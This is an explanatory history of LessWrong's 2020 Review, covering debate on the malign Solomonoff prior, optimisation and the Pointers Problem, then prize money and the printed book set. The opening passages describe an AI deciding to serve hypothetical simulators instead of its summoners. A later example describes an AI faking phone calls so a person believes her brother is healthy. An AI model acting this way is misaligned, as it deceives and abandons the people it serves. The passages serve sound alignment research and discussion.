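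Vanessa Kosoy thought Xu had made the danger look too much like a quirk of the Solomonoff prior. She thought it threatens any sufficiently powerful AI that forms hypotheses about its own observations and prefers simple ones. A physical theory has to describe the universe and then use extra bits to specify where the AI is in it. Simulators can avoid needing many of those extra bits by building their simulation around the AI's point of view and placing the output where a simple program will read it.

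She illustrated this with a story in which wizards summon a godlike being to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid. It decides that simulators would have good reason to focus on someone so powerful, and sets out to please them instead of the wizards.

A commenter found this weird by human standards and was confident that no theory about simulators could persuade them to stab their family. Kosoy replied that such theories seem unconvincing only because nobody has developed them yet, and that people might believe one if it explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain.

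They also discussed having the AI stop and ask for help when its leading hypotheses disagree. This fails if the malign hypotheses have nearly all the probability. Another participant estimated that such a method would work only if the true hypothesis were at most about 30 bits longer than the malign ones. Kosoy hoped to close the gap with infra-Bayesian physicalism, her theory of how an AI could reason about itself as part of the physical world, but the other participant doubted it would be enough.

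The argument is still under discussion, and LessWrong's topic page *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, lists several later posts. In one from August 2022, Charlie Steiner accepted that the prior is malign but said it was not a big deal. David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, agreed with Kosoy that the conclusion does not depend much on Solomonoff's mathematics. Cole Wyeth became more sympathetic in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), because a Solomonoff predictor does not account for running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Wyeth thought this mistake might make the predictor vulnerable to attack, but still had many reservations. Kosoy's account of where the weakness lies has therefore held up well, although nobody has shown that a practical AI would have this weakness.

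### A definition of optimisation

Xu's argument depends on beings that steer their universe towards a goal. Flint proposed a way to recognise such steering in any physical system without first dividing it into an optimiser and the thing being optimised. He defined an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, even when something disturbs it along the way.

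A ball in a bowl is an optimising system because it tends to settle at the bottom wherever it starts, and it rolls back if someone nudges it. A ball on a flat table is not an optimising system, because after a nudge it stops somewhere else. A building site with its workers is also an optimising system. If a storm knocks down a wall, the workers rebuild it, and the site still ends up as a house. The system is the whole site, since the bricks would not arrange themselves and the workers could not build a house without them.

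Kosoy thought the definition was a useful perspective because people discussing AI risk use the word "optimization" loosely and often mean different things by it. But she had reservations about Flint's claims for its relevance and applications. One reason for caution is that the ball in the bowl meets the definition but is harmless. To judge whether an AI that meets it is dangerous, one would also need to know what the AI is steering towards and how large a disturbance it can overcome.

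At least one other researcher adopted Flint's definition. In a review on the Alignment Forum, they used it for external optimisation, which they distinguished from internal optimisation, where a system searches through options. The distinction is helpful because people can look for external optimisation in what a system does, even when they don't understand its inner workings.

### Why values are hard to point to

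"The Pointers Problem" concerns what people would want an AI to pursue. Wentworth argued that human values depend on latent variables, which are things people believe in but do not observe directly.

Suppose Maya wants her brother abroad to be healthy, but she knows about his health only from phone calls and photos. An AI that tried to make her believe he was healthy could fake the calls. To do what she wants, it has to act on his actual health, which is a variable in her picture of the world.

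The AI's model may be better than Maya's but contain no such variable. It might represent her brother as a vast number of interacting cells. Maya wants to maximise the expected value of *u*(*Z*), where *Z* stands for the variables in her model and *u* for how much she values each outcome. The AI's model has different variables, *W*, so it needs a translation *f* from *W* to *Z* to maximise the expected value of *u*(*f*(*W*)). Maya's observations don't settle what *f* should be, because many translations could fit the same calls and photos. There may be no correct translation. For example, if Maya also cared about the happiness of her ancestors' spirits, a more accurate model might contain nothing that corresponded to them.

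In his self-review, Wentworth said the post's contribution was to express a very confusing problem using only standard Bayesian mathematics. He admitted that its mathematical clarity had not made the post accessible. Kosoy pointed out that the problem was very similar to the "ontological crisis" De Blanc had already described, in which an agent replaces its model of the world and has to work out what its old goals mean in the new one. So Wentworth had found a new formulation more than a new problem, but the formulation is still useful because it specifies exactly what a solution would have to provide.

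By the time of the Review, Christiano was working on a closely related problem, Eliciting Latent Knowledge, which is how to make an AI report what it knows about things that people cannot check. An AI that reported its knowledge in human terms would need much the same translation as Maya's. One reviewer considered Christiano's 2020 post "Inaccessible information" historically important as a stepping stone to this research, which by then had a lot of support.

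### Whether an AI might learn human values anyway

"Alignment By Default" gave a reason to think the translation might be easier than it looks. Wentworth proposed that the world contains "natural abstractions", patterns so useful for prediction that different learning systems will discover them. A person and an AI that both see many forests will probably both develop a concept of a tree, because the pattern is in the forests, not just in the observer's mind.

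Wentworth suggested that human values might be a natural abstraction too. An AI trained to predict events on Earth has to predict people's behaviour, which is easier with a concept of what they value. Developers could then use a fairly small amount of feedback to pick out a concept the AI already had, much as a few labelled photos could teach the word "tree" to a system that already recognised trees.

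The feedback might pick out the wrong concept. If the people giving it make predictable mistakes, "what the raters will approve of" fits the data better than "what people value". Wentworth himself put the chance of alignment succeeding by default at about 10%.

Two reviewers cared little about that estimate. One thought the pathway would be very interesting as a technique that developers used deliberately. The other asked whether the post described a fairly direct route to an aligned superintelligence, regardless of what would happen by default. A donor commenting on *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* had dismissed the possibility as too unlikely to think about, but found the argument surprisingly convincing.

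The first half of the argument looks stronger now than it did in 2020. Language models trained mainly to predict text can discuss human values in detail, so they have evidently learned a good deal about them. The second half is harder to judge, because a model can understand what people value and still act on whatever earned approval in training. Wentworth has continued to work on the theory with David Lorell. They study "natural latents" to find conditions under which one agent's latent variables can be translated into another's.

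## The prizes and the book

### Prizes for authors

The LessWrong team used the votes to award prize money. *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* described two pools. Lightcone put $10,000 into the Review Vote pool, which the moderators divided mainly according to the vote. Readers' donations went into the Unit of Caring pool, and Lightcone offered to match the first $5,000.

The moderators awarded top prizes of $1,000 and honourable mentions of $500 from the $10,000 Review Vote pool. They compared the various tallies of the vote, which had mostly the same posts at the top. Arnold had considered paying extra for the top two posts, but the largest prize he announced was $1,000.

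Twelve users donated $1,770, well short of the matching limit, and Lightcone's contribution brought the pool to $3,540. The users gave $1,375 to thank particular authors and $395 for the moderators to use as they saw fit.

Arnold first planned for readers to give money directly to authors. He suggested giving $20 to $50 for a post that had slightly improved the reader's life, and weighing a post with a crucial insight for the whole world against the charities the reader might otherwise support. In the end, the donation buttons paid into the pool and the moderators divided it, guided by the donors' wishes. The team wanted the money to reward posts that advanced rationality and intellectual progress. Having moderators divide the money also gave some protection against donors favouring tribal posts, as Arnold had feared they would, but it meant donors couldn't be sure their money would reach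 the author they had chosen.

One member of the Lightcone team listed personal donations of $450, about a quarter of the total. This donor picked posts outside the top 15, which were less likely to win money from the other pool, and looked for posts with new information that had changed the donor's own plans. They gave $50 for an essay on indoor lighting that had led them to buy lamps, and $100 for Jeffrey Ladish's "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction", which had convinced them that nuclear risk was not among the ten things they most needed to think about. Donors could use the second pool this way to reward posts that had helped a few people a great deal but hadn't won enough votes.

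A single payment of $1,000 could encourage somebody but was far less than the full-time income Arnold hoped authors would eventually earn. He later had doubts about the prizes' value even as encouragement. In *Prizes for the 2021 Review* (2023), he noted that many winners already worked for organisations that gave them time to write, so the money was just a nice bonus. But each year some new top authors didn't have such jobs.

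### Prizes for reviewers

The team had promised at least $2,000 for helpful reviews and paid $3,600.

| Total per person | Reviewers |
|---|---|
| $600 | AllAmericanBreakfast |
| $500 | John Wentworth |
| $400 | Vanessa Kosoy |
| $200 | Steven Byrnes, Zvi Mowshowitz |
| $100 | Zack M. Davis, Abram Demski, Daniel Kokotajlo, Richard Korzekwa, David Manheim, Neel Nanda, Yoav Ravid, Charlie Steiner, Adam Zerner, and the users Elizabeth, magfrump, MondSemmel, niplav, nostalgebraist, philh, TurnTrout and Vika |

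Vaniver announced these prizes in five rounds of $400, $700, $900, $1,300 and $300, in the comments on *2020 Review: The Discussion Phase*. Most individual reviews earned $100. He had considered going back at the end to give out larger prizes, but Arnold persuaded him that it was more useful to show people, while they were still writing, what the team valued. Vaniver then raised Kosoy's prize for reviewing "The ground of optimization" to $200. The last $300 went to three people who had kept reviewing after the final vote began.

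Authors could earn prizes for reviewing their own work, as Wentworth did with "The Pointers Problem". Lightcone's staff were ineligible for prizes, so Vaniver withdrew one he had meant to give his colleague Ruby and gave another colleague, Ben Pace, an honourable mention without money. The user Bucky was also ineligible because Arnold had hired him separately to write in-depth reviews.

### The reviews Arnold found useful

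When he announced the prizes, Arnold described four kinds of review that had helped him. Some reminded him that a good post existed and explained why it mattered, like Kokotajlo's review of Hubinger's 11 proposals. Others were self-reviews by authors who had learned a lot since writing. The user niplav, for example, worried about several mistakes in an essay on forecasting accuracy. Niplav's thoroughness impressed Arnold, who thought the Review was a good time to fix mistakes in otherwise good posts. He also valued in-depth reviews that explored an idea and its applications, such as Wentworth's and Kosoy's on the Solomonoff prior.

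The remaining kind, critical reviews, looked for errors and omissions. AllAmericanBreakfast wrote a critical review of "Studies on Slack", Scott Alexander's essay about what happens when competition leaves people or animals more or less room to spare. The essay describes an experiment in which scientists hoped that each population of beetles would evolve smaller families to keep itself alive. Instead, Alexander wrote, the beetles became cannibals, eating other beetles' young so that they could have more of their own without the population growing.

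AllAmericanBreakfast traced this to a 1976 paper, *Group selection among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, and objected that Alexander had made cannibalism sound like the only way the beetles evolved to limit their numbers. The story serves as a warning that selection between groups can produce something nastier than the restraint people hoped for, and the experiment is weaker evidence for that if the beetles also limited their numbers in other ways. Arnold said the review had taught him new facts about the world and had contributed to a comprehensive critique of the essay.

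Ladish's post on nuclear war estimated a less than 1% chance that even a full-scale nuclear exchange would cause human extinction. Bucky reviewed the supporting claims one by one, rating the figure of 14,000 warheads worldwide as true, and the claim that their average yield was below a megaton as probably true but possibly misleading. TurnTrout, who received $100, wrote only a short comment on Ladish's confidence that military planners had thought deeply about how nuclear war would affect the climate. TurnTrout was extremely sceptical of this, citing Daniel Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine*. Arnold thought the comment had drawn attention to a missing piece of the argument, and Ladish replied to it. The team was right to pay for short comments too, since checking every number would not have exposed a mistaken assumption about the planners.

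Arnold had wanted more factual checks since the 2019 Review, when he counted only two or three. He made a point of rewarding them that year because they took more effort and too few people wrote them. AllAmericanBreakfast had won $100 then too, partly for looking into how the manioc plant works.

### Larger prizes, paid sooner

| Review | Prizes for authors | Prizes for reviewers | Date of main prize announcement |
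|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2,000 | Up to $2,000 | December 2020 |
| 2019 | $2,000 | Up to $2,000 | December 2021 |
| 2020 | $13,540 in two pools | $3,600 | February 2022 |
| 2021 | $16,300, of which one author declined $1,000 | At least $4,425 | February 2023 |

In the 2018 Review, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant each received $200 for "Embedded Agents", and Kosoy received $300 for three reviews. The budgets for authors and reviewers were equal in each of the first two years. In 2020, reviewers received much more in total than before, but only about a fifth of all the prize money, not counting whatever Arnold paid Bucky.

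The organisers also paid much sooner. In the first two years, more than ten months passed between the voting results and the prizes, and Arnold apologised for the second delay. In 2022, he announced the prizes 18 days after the results. The timing mattered because he had argued that paying now was a credible way to show that good posts would earn money later.

The next year, he spread the money over more posts. Authors received $800, $600, $400 or $100 per post, and Wentworth earned $2,800 because many of his posts placed well. Holden Karnofsky declined his $1,000 to avoid a possible conflict of interest. Arnold said he would have wanted much larger prizes before the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had funded many projects in AI safety and related fields.

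Moderators kept the final say. The post "Elephant seal 2" came 39th in the weighted vote, but Arnold refused to give it a prize or to reward a popular review of it.

Prizes for reviewers rose too. In *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* (2023), Arnold said he tried to give at least $50 to $100 for any review that showed some effort. The largest prize until then had been $200, but he offered $500 or more for in-depth reviews of posts that had ranked highly in the preliminary vote. In the 2022 Review, ten people shared $1,300 in the first round of reviewer prizes.

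### The decision to print a third set

Arnold announced the review in December 2021 in *The 2020 Review*, where he said the team had not committed to publishing another set of books. It would first see how many people wanted the 2019 set, which was about to go on sale. The 2018 set had sold nearly all of its 4,000 copies. More than 300 were still in Australia, because the team had ordered in a hurry without considering the country's small population. The team had also tried shipping to about 25 countries, but sold very few copies in most of them.

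According to *2020 Review: Final Voting*, the team was still considering many options in late January 2022, including another book set like the last one, textbooks inspired by the winning posts, and no books at all. It still hadn't decided when it awarded the prizes in February.

Arnold announced *The Carving of Reality* in *Book Launch* on 16 August 2023, more than 18 months after the voting results. The set contained 43 essays by 29 authors and cost $30. Each of its four volumes combined two themes.

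| Volume | Essays | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination & Constraint | 16 | How people work together and what gets in the way |
| Alignment & Agency | 9 | How agency works and how to build a powerful AI that does what people want |
| Timelines & Takeoff | 7 | When and how powerful technology might permanently change the world |
| Reality & Reason | 11 | How to form an accurate picture of the world |

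The idea of pairing themes came from the essays on coordination, which often discussed what made coordination hard. The first volume's foreword uses microCOVID.org as its example, because a shared risk budget let housemates avoid the negotiations that had led many people to give up visiting friends. Some houses went further and let people do whatever they wanted if they paid their housemates $1 per microCOVID, so a conversation with a risk of 50 microCOVIDs would cost $50.

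The team made the books' artwork with Midjourney, an AI image generator. The LessWrong logo on the spine of the coordination volume was out of line with those on the other volumes, and some people joked that this proved coordination is hard. The team arranged sales only through Amazon in the United States, because doing so elsewhere took too much work, but a reader also found the books on Amazon's German and British sites.

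### Which essays got in

Four of the nine essays in Alignment & Agency were Hubinger's overview, Wentworth's "The Pointers Problem" and "Alignment By Default", and Christiano's "Inaccessible information". The others were:

- Abram Demski's "An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions", which argues for replacing the usual theory of expected utility with one that has no explicit utility function
- Scott Garrabrant's "Introduction to Cartesian Frames", which formalises agency in terms of which facts about the world an agent can make true
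- Andrew Critch's "Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety"
- the introduction to Richard Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles"
- "Choosing the Zero Point", by a user called Orthonormal

Kokotajlo wrote three of the seven essays in Timelines & Takeoff. "The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over" points out that people would have to act before the takeover. "Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds" argues that the point of no return will probably come before AI speeds up economic growth. His third essay looks for precedents in the conquests of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso. The volume also contains Ladish's post on nuclear war, Katja Grace's study of sudden jumps in technological progress, Alex Zhu's "How uniform is the neocortex?", and Scott Alexander's essay on biological anchors.

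Alexander's essay is the clearest departure from the vote. Cotra's report came first among voters with 1000+ karma, but the book contains Alexander's account of it instead. He published the essay in 2022, so it couldn't have competed in a review of 2020 posts. Arnold had planned for the sequences or books to include Yudkowsky's critique of the report and Karnofsky's reply, but neither is in the printed set, and he didn't explain the change in his announcement. Alexander covers both the model and Yudkowsky's objections, so readers of the book can still follow the argument.

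"The ground of optimization" is also missing, although it came 10th or 11th. Another of Flint's essays, "Search versus design", is in Reality & Reason, along with Xu's on the Solomonoff prior. Arnold gave no reason for this choice either. He said that for the earlier books, the team had gone down the ranking until it ran out of room, skipping posts that didn't suit a book, such as an annual review of AI charities that was always extremely long and of little interest three years later.

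"Luna Lovegood and the Chamber of Secrets" is a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. A reviewer thought it deserved a place in the book on merit but wanted the team to disqualify it on legal and ethical grounds, because fan fiction must remain non-commercial and the team would be selling the book. Vaniver agreed that it couldn't go in a book sold for revenue but still thought it was worth reviewing. The story does not appear in *The Carving of Reality*.

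### After the third set

No later Review has produced a printed set. LessWrong's page of best posts offers books only for 2018, 2019 and 2020. In February 2024, the team opened "The LeastWrong", a web collection of the top 50 posts from each Review. The team explained that only a small fraction of the essays' readers had seen the books, which took a very long time to make and needed constant attention to shipping, sales and reprints.

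The web collection sorts the posts into six "books": Rationality, Optimization, World, Practical, AI Strategy, and Technical AI Safety. The team made artwork for each post by asking GPT-4 for three visual metaphors for the essay, using them in Midjourney prompts, and choosing a favourite from about a dozen images. Posts stay dark on the page until a logged-in user opens them, and some people in user tests enjoyed filling in the picture. Several users disliked the collection's name because it seemed to imply that these were the least wrong posts anywhere.

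At the same time, the team added prediction markets, in which users bet on whether a post with more than 100 karma will reach the top 50 in its year's Review. If the market probability is above 50%, the post's karma score turns gold. This partly addresses the complaint that the Review rewards authors too late, because a forecast of the result can appear while people are still discussing the post.

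The Review still has three phases. According to LessWrong's page on the process, users nominate posts for about two weeks, review them for four weeks and hold the final vote over two weeks. The Review of 2024 posts opened on 1 December 2025, and the team published the results on 7 February 2026. Every Review since the second has opened in the first five days of December, so the next one, covering posts from 2025, is due in early December 2026.
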